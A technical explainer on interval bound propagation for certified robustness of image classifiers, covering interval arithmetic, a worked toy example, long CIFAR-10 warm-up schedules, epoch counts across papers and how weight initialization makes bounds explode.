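# Long warm-up schedules and epoch counts in interval bound propagation training

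## How training with interval bounds works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on every quantity inside a neural network as the network's input varies within a small range. Researchers train with it to get networks whose predictions they can prove stable under small changes to the input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to beat more elaborate methods on several image benchmarks, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the strongest methods still rely on it. An IBP training step takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Yet the best early results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 2,000 to 3,200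 passes through the training data, because the size of the input changes used in training had to increase very slowly.

### Attacks and proofs

An image classifier passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described how small changes to the picture, chosen to do the most damage, make such classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for a human to notice.

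A change of this kind is an adversarial perturbation. Proving anything about it requires a limit on its size, which work on IBP mostly sets with a single number, the perturbation radius ε. Each input value may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. For CIFAR-10 images scaled from 0 to 1, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel.

The obvious way to test whether a network is robust is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that makes the network's answer worse and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. If PGD finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust in that range, but finding none doesn't prove that it is robust, since another attack might have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a handwritten "eight" and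 ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found only images that the network classified correctly, but an exhaustive search of the same range found one that the network classified as a "two".

Trying every possible image is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, even if it changes only in whole brightness steps. Exact solvers avoid trying every image, but Kaulen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable in every case as networks grow. Gowal and colleagues allowed their solver ten minutes per test image. If it ran out of time and a simpler fallback also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable to attack.

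The same difficulty arises during training. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the true class scores badly against the others. For robustness one would like to lower the worst loss anywhere within the radius, but computing that worst loss exactly is as hard as the exact check. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the two ways around this as an inequality:

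loss at the image an attack finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from guaranteed bounds

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on perturbed inputs found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It often produces networks that resist attacks well, but the worst-case loss may still be much higher than this bound. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which guarantees that the worst-case loss is no higher than the value reached. Of the common methods for computing an upper bound, IBP requires the least computation.

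### The interval rules

Most layers of a classifier are affine: they multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add a vector b. Convolutional layers are affine too. Suppose each input to such a layer lies in an interval with centre μ and half-width r. The outputs then lie in intervals with centre μ' and half-width r', where

μ' = Wμ + b

r' = |W|r

and |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. A weight of −3 turns an interval around, but it stretches it threefold just as a weight of +3 does. In the worst case all the inputs move in the unhelpful direction at once, so the stretched half-widths add up. At the first layer μ is the image itself and every entry of r is ε.

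Simple non-linear units separate the affine layers. These are usually rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the lower bound l and upper bound u gives the new bounds max(0, l) and max(0, u). A ReLU is inactive if its bounds prove that its input is never positive, so it outputs zero throughout the radius. It is active if the bounds prove that its input is never negative, so it changes nothing. It is unstable if the bounds prove neither.

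After the last layer, IBP has an interval for every class score. Gowal and colleagues build a worst-case output from the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. If the true class still has the highest score, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. They tighten this test by folding the subtraction of one class score from another into the last affine layer and bounding the difference directly. The bound is tighter because the two scores usually depend on the same hidden units, so part of their variation cancels. If the margin, which is the true class's score minus another class's score, has a positive lower bound for every other class, the prediction is proven not to change within the radius.

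### A worked example

An example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden ReLU units, A and B. Unit A receives x₁ + x₂ and unit B receives x₁ − x₂. With two classes there is one margin, which the last layer computes as A − B − 0.5. Without perturbation, A is 0.9, B is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, so the prediction is correct.

Now let ε = 0.04. Both inputs have half-width 0.04, and the weights into each hidden unit all have absolute value 1, so both hidden half-widths are 0.08. Unit A lies in [0.82, 0.98] and unit B in [0.02, 0.18]. Both units are active, so ReLU does not change the intervals. The margin has centre 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 and half-width 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, which gives [0.14, 0.46]. The lower end is positive, so the proof is complete.

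At ε = 0.1, the hidden half-widths grow to 0.2. Unit A lies in [0.7, 1.1]. The input to B lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so B is unstable, and ReLU cuts its interval to [0, 0.3]. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

No attack succeeds, however. When B is on, the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at least 0.3. When B is off, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, which is at least 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.3. The bound of −0.1 came from combining A at its lowest with B at its highest, but no single input produces both, because A reaches 0.7 only if x₁ = 0.4 and B reaches 0.3 only if x₁ = 0.6.

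For this network, the IBP lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, so IBP can certify the prediction only up to ε = 0.075, although it holds up to ε = 0.15. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic keeps one interval per unit and doesn't track how the units vary together. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that in a deeper network each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

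The looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. Suppose we replace A and B with a single unit that receives 2x₂, and let the margin be that unit minus 0.5. Wherever B was on, the new network computes the same margin as the old one. But at ε = 0.1 its hidden unit lies in [0.6, 1.0] and its margin in [0.1, 0.5], so IBP proves the margin is positive, and its bounds are exact. Minimizing the IBP loss pushes a network towards weights like these. Gowal and colleagues measured how tight the bounds become by comparing IBP's bound on the error rate with the bound from their much slower solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 the two were 68.44% and 67.96%. At ε = 2/255 the gap was wider, 55.88% against 49.98%. So IBP bounds can be nearly tight, but only on networks trained to make them so. At the start of training the bounds are still loose, which is where the trouble with schedules begins.

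### The loss

Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y)

Here y is the true class, z the ordinary outputs, ẑ(ε) the worst-case outputs at radius ε, and ℓ the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the clean data and the guarantee. With two classes and a margin m, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This gives an ordinary loss of 0.554 for the original network in the example. The worst-case loss computed from interval bounds is 0.626 at ε = 0.04 and 0.744 at ε = 0.1, although the true worst-case loss at ε = 0.1 is only 0.644. With κ = 1/2, the total loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.649.

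If ε = 0, the half-widths at the input are zero, and multiplying by |W| keeps them zero at every layer. The lower and upper bounds therefore equal the ordinary values, and ẑ(0) = z. The two loss terms are then equal, so L = ℓ(z, y) for any κ, which is ordinary training. A small ε changes training only slightly, so it is possible to move gradually from the ordinary problem to the robust one by increasing ε.

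### Schedules, errors and steps

A schedule sets the value of ε at each point of training and has up to three phases: a nominal phase where ε is 0, a ramp where ε rises from 0 to its target, and a full-radius phase where ε stays at the target until training ends. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, write the three lengths as a sum, so 1+80+79 means one pass through the data at ε = 0, 80 on the ramp and 79 at the full radius. The nominal phase and the ramp together make up the warm-up, although Gowal and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues use that word for the nominal phase alone. The schedule of Gowal and colleagues also lowers κ linearly during the ramp, from 1 to a final value of 0 or 1/2, whichever gave the better result.

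Two error rates describe the finished network. Standard error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network misclassifies. Verified error is the share of test inputs for which the checking method cannot prove a correct prediction throughout the radius. Some papers report the complements, clean accuracy and certified accuracy. An input that the network misclassifies when unperturbed counts towards both error rates. Verified error also depends on the checker (the same network above has 68.44% with one and 67.96% with another), so figures from different papers are comparable only if the checkers match.

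Gowal and colleagues report these rates for three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, along with the error under a PGD attack:

| Training | Standard error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.66% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 20.33% | 75.95% | no useful bound within the time limit |
| IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

The true share of test images that some perturbation can defeat lies between 65.23% and 67.96% for the IBP network, and between 75.95% and 100% for the adversarially trained network. The IBP network's guarantee comes with a high standard error, as it misclassifies about half of the unperturbed images. However, Shi and colleagues note, citing a later paper by Zhang and colleagues, that the IBP result also involved some adversarial training.

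Schedule lengths are measured in steps or epochs. Each step computes the average loss over a batch of images and updates the weights once. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Shi and colleagues use batches of 128, so an epoch takes 391 steps, the last on a batch of only 80 images.

Batch sizes differ a great deal between papers, so the same number of training steps can mean very different numbers of epochs. Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,600 on CIFAR-10, which makes 100,000 steps equal to 3,200 epochs. With batches of 128, the same number of steps would be about 256 epochs.

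## The long schedules of 2018 to 2021

### The CIFAR-10 recipe

Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps in three phases. They kept ε at 0 for the first 5,000 steps, raised it to its final value over the next 50,000, and held it there for the last 45,000. With 1,600 images in a batch, an epoch takes 31.25 steps, so the schedule was 160+1600+1440 epochs in the notation introduced earlier. The ramp took half of the run, but raising ε slowly only partly explains the schedule's length, because training continued for another 1,440 epochs at the full radius.

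Training ended with ε 10% above the test radius, which means 8.8/255 for a test radius of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues had found that training at a somewhat larger radius than necessary helps robustness carry over to images outside the training set. ε grew from 0 to 8.8/255 over 1,600 epochs, or by one brightness step (1/255) about every 182 epochs (5,700 training steps).

The weight on the ordinary loss, κ, also fell as ε rose. Early in the ramp, therefore, the perturbations were small and the worst-case loss computed from them had little weight. If the final κ was 1/2, the worst-case loss had a weight of only 12.5% a quarter of the way up the ramp, when the radius was 2.2/255.

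The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, started at 0.001, and Gowal and colleagues divided it by ten at steps 60,000 and 90,000. The ramp ended at step 55,000, so the learning rate stayed at its initial value while the radius was growing. In the recipes for the other datasets, the first cut also comes shortly after the ramp ends.

Random shifts and mirroring varied the training images from one epoch to the next. The runs used 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for machine learning.

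### The shape of the ramp

A linear ramp raises ε by the same amount at every step, even at the beginning, before the network has been trained to keep its bounds tight. A gentler ramp could, for example, increase ε with the fourth power of the elapsed time during the first quarter, then linearly at the slope it has reached. The table compares this curve with the linear ramp, using the CIFAR-10 phase lengths and a final radius of 8.8/255. The last column gives the weight of the worst-case loss when κ falls linearly to 1/2.

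| Part of ramp completed | Training step | ε × 255, linear | ε × 255, gentle start | Weight of worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 11,250 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 6.25% |
| 1/4 | 17,500 | 2.20 | 0.68 | 12.5% |
| 1/2 | 30,000 | 4.40 | 3.38 | 25% |
| 3/4 | 42,500 | 6.60 | 6.09 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 55,000 | 8.80 | 8.80 | 50% |

An eighth of the way through the ramp, the radius on the gentle curve is still less than a twentieth of a brightness step, while the linear ramp has passed a full step. To make up the difference, the gentle curve climbs about 23% faster than the linear ramp after the first quarter. The number of epochs therefore doesn't fully describe a schedule, because two ramps of equal length can have very different radii early in training.

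### The same method on other datasets

IBP did not always require thousands of epochs. Gowal and colleagues also trained on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, which they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. The phases, converted to epochs and rounded, were as follows.

| Dataset | Total steps | Nominal + ramp + full radius, in epochs | Total epochs |
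|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3 + 17 + 80 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 160 + 1,600 + 1,440 | 3,200 |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 110 + 1,100 + 990 | 2,200 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 200,000 | 8 + 80 + 72 | 160 |

Gowal and colleagues give inconsistent figures for SVHN: 2,200 epochs, 100,000 steps and a batch size of 50. SVHN has 73,257 training images, so 100,000 batches of 50 would amount to only 68 epochs. With batches of 1,600, as on CIFAR-10, 100,000 steps come to 2,184 epochs. The batch size of 50 is therefore probably an error, and the table assumes that the other two figures are right.

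The epoch counts for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 32, but the step counts differ by less than a factor of two because the CIFAR-10 runs used much larger batches. Training on ImageNet took the most steps but only 160 epochs, because the dataset has well over a million training images.

Batch size doesn't explain everything. On MNIST the largest training radius was 0.4, or 102 brightness steps, and ε reached it in 10,000 training steps, rising nearly 60 times as fast per step as on CIFAR-10. Digits are far easier to classify than photographs, so a network can perhaps adapt more quickly. Each dataset has only its own recipe, so the comparison doesn't show whether CIFAR-10 needed such a slow rise.

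### Training without a ramp

Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of starting ε at its final value as part of an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure what each contributes. They used MNIST at ε = 0.4, a radius they chose to be difficult for IBP, and trained each variant ten times on each of three network sizes.

Two of the parts turned out to be refinements. Training used cross-entropy instead of the softplus loss, and it folded the subtraction of class scores into the last layer. With a ramp but neither refinement, the median verified error was 30.09% for the small network and 18.32% for the large one. Adding both refinements lowered these errors by about five points and two points, to 24.94% and 16.33%.

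Removing the ramp had a much larger effect. No network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues left these runs out of their table because the networks had failed to train.

A classifier that answers "1" to every picture in the MNIST test set scores exactly 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 images show that digit. The digit 1 is also the most common in the training set, so "1" is the best answer for a network that ignores its input. The best of the failed runs seem to have produced networks of this kind.

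A network that gives every image the same scores is useless as a classifier but perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its output. Its interval bounds can have zero width. If it always predicts "one", its predictions on images of ones are both correct and provable. Training can therefore drift toward such a network when the worst-case loss is large.

The two-input network from the worked example shows how the attraction depends on ε. A network that ignores its input and always produces a margin of 0 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, at every radius. The two-input network's worst-case loss, computed from interval bounds, was lower than this at ε = 0.04 (0.626) but higher at ε = 0.1 (0.744), even though no perturbation of that size can change its prediction. The two losses are equal at ε = 0.075, the largest radius at which IBP can certify the two-input network's prediction.

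At ε = 0.1 there was also a better solution, the rewritten network with a single hidden unit, which has a margin of at least 0.1 and a loss of 0.644. An optimizer starting from the original network at this radius can therefore lower its loss either by rearranging the weights to make the bounds tight or by making the network ignore the input. If ε starts near zero, ignoring the input would increase the loss, and the optimizer has time to rearrange the weights before ε grows. Shi and colleagues report that without a long warm-up, certified training easily diverges or gets stuck at a degenerate solution. The toy example is consistent with this, but it can't prove that large networks fail in the same way.

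Gowal and colleagues' main reason for scheduling ε carefully is that interval bounds explode inside larger networks. Their ablation compares a ramp with no ramp, so it doesn't show how long the ramp has to be. The ramp that made training work on MNIST took only 17 epochs.

### How much length helped

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained 17 small and medium-sized network designs on CIFAR-10 with ramps of 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs. They compared the best, median and worst verified errors across designs.

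When the ramp was short and κ was 0 from the start, so that training never used the ordinary loss, IBP did not converge reliably on all the networks. Many IBP runs also ended with verified errors well above the best, and the outcome depended strongly on the network's design and its random starting weights. Some CIFAR-10 networks could still train successfully with a ramp of a few dozen epochs, but success was less reliable, so part of the benefit of a long schedule was a lower risk of a bad run.

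Mixing in the ordinary loss also made training somewhat more stable, according to Zhang and colleagues, who recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe starting point. The final value of κ strongly affected the balance between standard and verified error, much more than its starting value did.

More epochs didn't always improve IBP. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.4 with a schedule of 10+50+140 epochs, twice the length used by Gowal and colleagues. The verified error of IBP rose by about one to two percentage points, while that of their own method, CROWN-IBP, fell from 12.84% to 12.06% at a test radius of 0.4. The extra epochs may not have caused the increase for IBP, because the new schedule also halved the initial learning rate and used batches of 256 instead of 100. With the larger batches, the run had about 47,000 steps, fewer than the original 60,000.

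### The successors on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues had suggested using tighter but slower bounds early in training to help with deeper and wider networks. CROWN-IBP does this by mixing such bounds with IBP during the ramp. It made training more stable and outperformed IBP at every ramp length in the short-ramp experiments. But for their best CIFAR-10 results, Zhang and colleagues kept the total of 3,200 epochs to compare the two methods under the conditions of the earlier work.

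Their schedule was 320+1600+1280. The nominal phase was twice as long as before, and the ramp had the same number of epochs. They reduced the batch size to 1,024 because their TPUs had half the memory of those Gowal and colleagues used. The smaller batch raised the total to about 156,000 steps. They also made the first learning rate cut at epoch 2,600 instead of 1,920. They estimate that these changes improved the results of both IBP and CROWN-IBP by about one percentage point.

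The table shows results at a test radius of 8/255, verified with IBP bounds. For the runs by Zhang and colleagues, it gives the results from whichever of three κ schedules produced the lowest verified error.

| Training | Epochs by phase | Batch size | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, IBP with an adversarial loss | 160+1600+1440 | 1,600 | 50.51% | 68.44% |
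| Zhang and colleagues, IBP | 320+1600+1280 | 1,024 | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP | 320+1600+1280 | 1,024 | 54.02% | 66.94% |

The top row's result comes from training that added an adversarial loss to IBP. Zhang and colleagues learned from the network's creators that without this loss, the verified error was 73.52% with IBP bounds, or 72.91% with the slower solver. The 72.91% figure also appears in the first version of the paper by Gowal and colleagues, where CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 350 epochs, so it may not be the result of 3,200 epochs of plain IBP. The 70.81% in the middle row is a better measure of that.

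The two lower rows use different κ schedules. When κ fell from 1 to 0 for both methods, CROWN-IBP reached 67.76% and IBP 70.81%. By using tighter bounds during the ramp, Zhang and colleagues therefore improved the result by about three percentage points with the same number of epochs.

Tighter bounds also required more computation per training step. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020) greatly reduced this computation in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* with a technique they call loss fusion. It let them train on Tiny ImageNet and Downscaled ImageNet, which have too many classes for earlier versions of the approach.

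Shi and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs, of which 900 were warm-up. This was down from the 1,920 warm-up epochs used for CROWN-IBP a year earlier, but it still left 1,100 epochs at the full radius. By then, a training step with either IBP or CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had a computational complexity similar to that of an ordinary step, according to Shi and colleagues, so the number of steps had become the main obstacle.

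Other researchers changed the method more deeply. Balunović and Vechev (2020) combined certified training with adversarial training. Lyu and colleagues (2021) replaced the ReLU with an adjustable activation function and used tighter linear bounds for verification. Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2021) used ℓ∞-distance neurons instead of the usual affine layers. Shi and colleagues note that both 2021 methods still required long training schedules.

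A distance neuron compares its inputs with a list of stored values and outputs the largest difference, plus a constant. If no input moves by more than ε, the output can't either, so the intervals can't grow from layer to layer. Exploding bounds therefore can't explain why these networks trained for so long.

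## Why interval bounds explode at the start of training

Ordinary affine layers have no such built-in limit. With the usual random starting weights, the intervals widen at every layer. Shi and colleagues attribute the long warm-ups in earlier work to this growth and to a surplus of inactive ReLU units. They measure the growth with the difference gain, the factor by which the average interval width grows from one layer to the next.

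### Deriving the gain

Let Δ be the width of a unit's interval (upper bound minus lower bound) before the ReLU, and δ the width after it. By the rule for affine layers, the widths at layer i are

Δᵢ = |Wᵢ| δᵢ₋₁

A unit with n inputs sums n products, each the absolute value of a weight times the width of an input's interval. In a fully connected layer, n is the number of units in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, it is the number of input values the filter covers, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has n = 576.

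Suppose that all the weights in a layer come from one distribution, independently of each other and of the earlier layers. Averaging over the random weights then gives

E(Δᵢ) = n · E|Wᵢ| · E(δᵢ₋₁)

The effect of the ReLU depends on a further assumption, that the distribution is symmetric about zero. Reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights then produces an equally likely unit whose interval [−u, −l] mirrors the original [l, u]. After the ReLU, the widths of the two intervals always add up to u − l. Unit B in the worked example had the interval [−0.1, 0.3], which the ReLU cuts to a width of 0.3. The mirror image [−0.3, 0.1] keeps a width of 0.1, and the sum is 0.4, the width of either interval before the ReLU. An active unit keeps its whole width and its inactive mirror image keeps none. On average, then, the ReLU halves the width:

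E(δᵢ) = ½ E(Δᵢ)

Putting the two results together gives the difference gain:

E(Δᵢ) / E(Δᵢ₋₁) = (n/2) · E|Wᵢ|

Biases shift an interval without widening it, so they don't affect the result if they are zero or, like the weights, symmetrically distributed. The independence assumption holds only at initialization, because the first training step makes the weights depend on the data and on one another.

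### The usual initializations

Standard initializations are designed to keep the ordinary signal at a steady size as it passes through the network. Each neuron's signal is a sum of n terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so its typical size grows only as √n, and weights of order 1/√n keep it steady. Interval widths are never negative and cannot cancel, so their sum grows as n. With the same weights, each layer therefore multiplies the interval width by a factor of order √n.

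By default, PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), so the gain is √n/4. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π).

Shi and colleagues measured the gains in a seven-layer network, averaging over 100 random draws. The table compares their measurements with closed-form values recomputed from the weight distributions. Xavier and Kaiming are two standard ways to initialize weights. Kaiming uses larger weights to compensate for the part of the ordinary signal that the ReLU removes.

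| Initialization | Weights | Gain | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | uniform, limit 1/√n | 0.250√n | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | variance 1/n | 0.399√n | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | variance 2/n | 0.564√n | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Kaiming, uniform | uniform, limit √(6/n) | 0.612√n | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
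| Orthogonal | not independent | no simple form | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| IBP initialization | Gaussian, σ = √(2π)/n | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The recomputed formulas agree with the measurements, but one of the formulas printed by Shi and colleagues does not. For Kaiming uniform, they give a gain of (√3/4)√n, or 78.4 at n = 32,768. A uniform distribution with limit √(6/n) has an average absolute value of √6/(2√n), so the gain is (√6/4)√n, or 110.85, as measured. Shi and colleagues also label the PyTorch default "Xavier (uniform)", but the original Xavier rule has a limit of √(3/n) for a layer with as many outputs as inputs. Its gain would be the (√3/4)√n that they print for Kaiming.

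All the long CIFAR-10 schedules described earlier started from one of the initializations that make interval bounds explode. Zhang et al. and Xu et al. used the PyTorch default, and Gowal et al. used orthogonal weights, whose gains are about 60% higher.

A larger gain slightly worsened the trained network. When Shi and colleagues switched plain IBP training of CNN-7, their seven-layer convolutional network, from the default to Kaiming initialization, its verified error on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.01% to 68.07% after 160 epochs. The increase is small given that the gain more than doubled at every layer, but these networks used batch normalization, which removes much of the difference in scale.

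### Growth through seven layers

CNN-7 has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units and a final classification layer. The six hidden layers have n = 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152 and 32,768. With the PyTorch default, every layer after the first multiplies the average width by √n/4. No ReLU precedes the first layer to halve the widths, so its factor is √27/2. The total growth, ignoring batch normalization and the edges of the image, is

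2.60 × 6 × 6 × 8.49 × 8.49 × 45.25 ≈ 305,000

The fully connected layer alone widens the intervals 45-fold because each of its units has 32,768 inputs.

The classification layer adds a further gain of √n/3, or 7.5 at n = 512, because each weight of a margin is the difference between two random weights and has an average absolute value of 2/(3√n). Altogether, the half-width of a margin in the untrained network is about 2.3 million times ε.

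The ordinary margins of an untrained network are close to zero. If the margin for each of the nine wrong classes has lower bound −h, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + 9eʰ). The table gives approximate values for ε in brightness steps of 1/255.

| ε × 255 | Half-width of a margin, h | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.04 | 360 | 360 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
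| 8 | 72,000 | 72,000 |

A network that gives every class the same score has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, at every radius. At the full radius, the untrained network's loss is about 30,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the interval widths. The widths hardly depend on the picture or its label, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to shrink the weights. This would push the network towards ignoring its input, as happened in the failed runs of Gowal and colleagues.

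The average widths are proportional to ε, so a small enough radius makes the loss manageable, but for the untrained network that radius is extremely small. The half-width of a margin already reaches 1 when ε is about a nine-thousandth of a brightness step. In Gowal and colleagues' ramp, ε passes this value in the first training step.

The falling κ also helps somewhat, because it gives the worst-case loss little weight early in the ramp. Suppose CNN-7 followed that ramp, with κ falling to 1/2, while its bounds stayed as loose as at initialization. After 100 steps of the ramp, the worst-case loss would be about 160, but with a weight of 0.1% it would add only 0.16 to the total loss. After 1,000 steps it would add 16. Training therefore has to tighten the bounds as ε rises, starting early, because the ramp can't work simply by keeping ε small. Shi and colleagues make the start gentler by increasing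 ε exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that.

The explosion affects the bounds much more than the network's actual outputs. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that when a ReLU network with standard random initialization is applied to a curve of inputs, the curve's expected length does not grow, and even shrinks slightly. Many researchers had believed that it grows exponentially with depth. The result is an average over random weights, so an attacker who chooses the worst direction could still move the output further, but it shows that a typical small change to the input doesn't grow in the way the intervals do.

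### An initialization with a gain of one

The remedy follows directly from the formula. For Gaussian weights the gain is (n/2) · σ√(2/π), and setting it to 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n

Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialization. At n = 32,768, its weights are typically about 42 times smaller than PyTorch's default weights. In CNN-7, the input intervals double in width at the first layer and then keep that width on average. If the classification layer follows the same rule, the worst-case loss at ε = 8/255 starts at about 2.4 instead of 72,000.

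Residual networks need an adjustment because they add a layer's input to its output. If the two have intervals of equal width, the sum has an interval twice as wide. Ten such connections would widen the intervals 1,024-fold, even if each layer had a gain of 1. The factor of 2 doesn't depend on n, so dividing the weights that follow each connection by 2 removes it.

IBP initialization weakens the ordinary signal because, for weights of a given size, interval widths grow in proportion to n while the signal grows only with √n. In a ReLU network with independent, zero-mean weights, each layer after the first multiplies the variance of the signal by (n/2) · Var(W). Kaiming initialization sets this factor to 1, while IBP initialization sets it to π/n, or about 0.005 at n = 576. Over the last five hidden layers of CNN-7, the signal's typical size shrinks by a factor of about seven million. Shi and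 colleagues show that the variance of the upper and lower bounds doesn't vanish like this, but the values between them become almost the same for every image. Early in the ramp, ε is small and training is close to ordinary training, which works poorly with such a weak signal. Shi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why IBP initialization may not lower the verified error by itself.

IBP initialization does little to reduce the growth of interval widths relative to the ordinary signal. From the pixels to the last hidden layer, the ratio of interval width to typical signal size grows by a factor of about 47 million with the PyTorch default and about 28 million with IBP initialization. Making all the weights smaller doesn't change this ratio, because it shrinks the intervals and the signal together. The factor of 1.6 between the two initializations comes only from replacing a uniform distribution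 with a Gaussian one.

Batch normalization partly undoes the effect for the same reason. It rescales each layer's ordinary outputs to a standard size, which widens the intervals again where those outputs have become small. Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the growth in interval width through CNN-7 with full batch normalization. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the default initialization and 11.56 with theirs. A few epochs later the values were 11.90 and 11.24. If these are natural logarithms, the default initialization gave intervals more than 100 times as wide in the first epoch, but only about twice as wide a few epochs later.

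Batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights that feed into it, so the early advantage probably arose during the first epoch, when training steps of a given size changed the small weights proportionally more. The network with the default initialization then caught up within a few epochs, so the extreme looseness of the bounds at the random starting weights can't by itself explain a ramp of hundreds of epochs.

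IBP initialization can be more useful in deeper networks. Shi and colleagues found that it lowered the verified error of a ResNeXt, a kind of residual network, on Tiny ImageNet, especially in the early epochs. Three years later, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) used it because it gives smaller bounds at the start of training, but kept the PyTorch default for most of its purely adversarially trained networks.

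### Loose bounds and wide bounds

An interval can be wide because the output varies a lot or because IBP overestimates the variation. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) separates the two causes with a measure called tightness, which is the width of the smallest possible interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its intervals are far too wide.

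Their theory mainly concerns deep linear networks, which have several affine layers without biases and no ReLUs. For such a network the two half-widths are

smallest possible: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁| ε

where ε here stands for a vector with the radius in every entry. The smallest interval comes from multiplying the matrices first and removing the minus signs afterwards, so that positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP removes the minus signs at every layer and loses the cancellation. In the worked example, with both hidden units active, the true half-width of the margin was 2ε and the IBP half-width was 4ε, which is a tightness of 0.5.

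For two layers of independent Gaussian weights with d hidden units between them, the tightness of IBP, meaning the ratio of the expected true width to the expected IBP width, is approximately √(π/(2d)). With d = 500 this ratio is 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. In a six-layer network with 500 units in every hidden layer, it is at most 0.056³ by Mao and colleagues' bound, so IBP overestimates the width by a factor of at least 5,700.

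These results don't depend on the variance of the weights, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales both half-widths equally and leaves the tightness unchanged. Mao and colleagues point out that IBP initialization therefore narrows the intervals without making them tighter in this sense.

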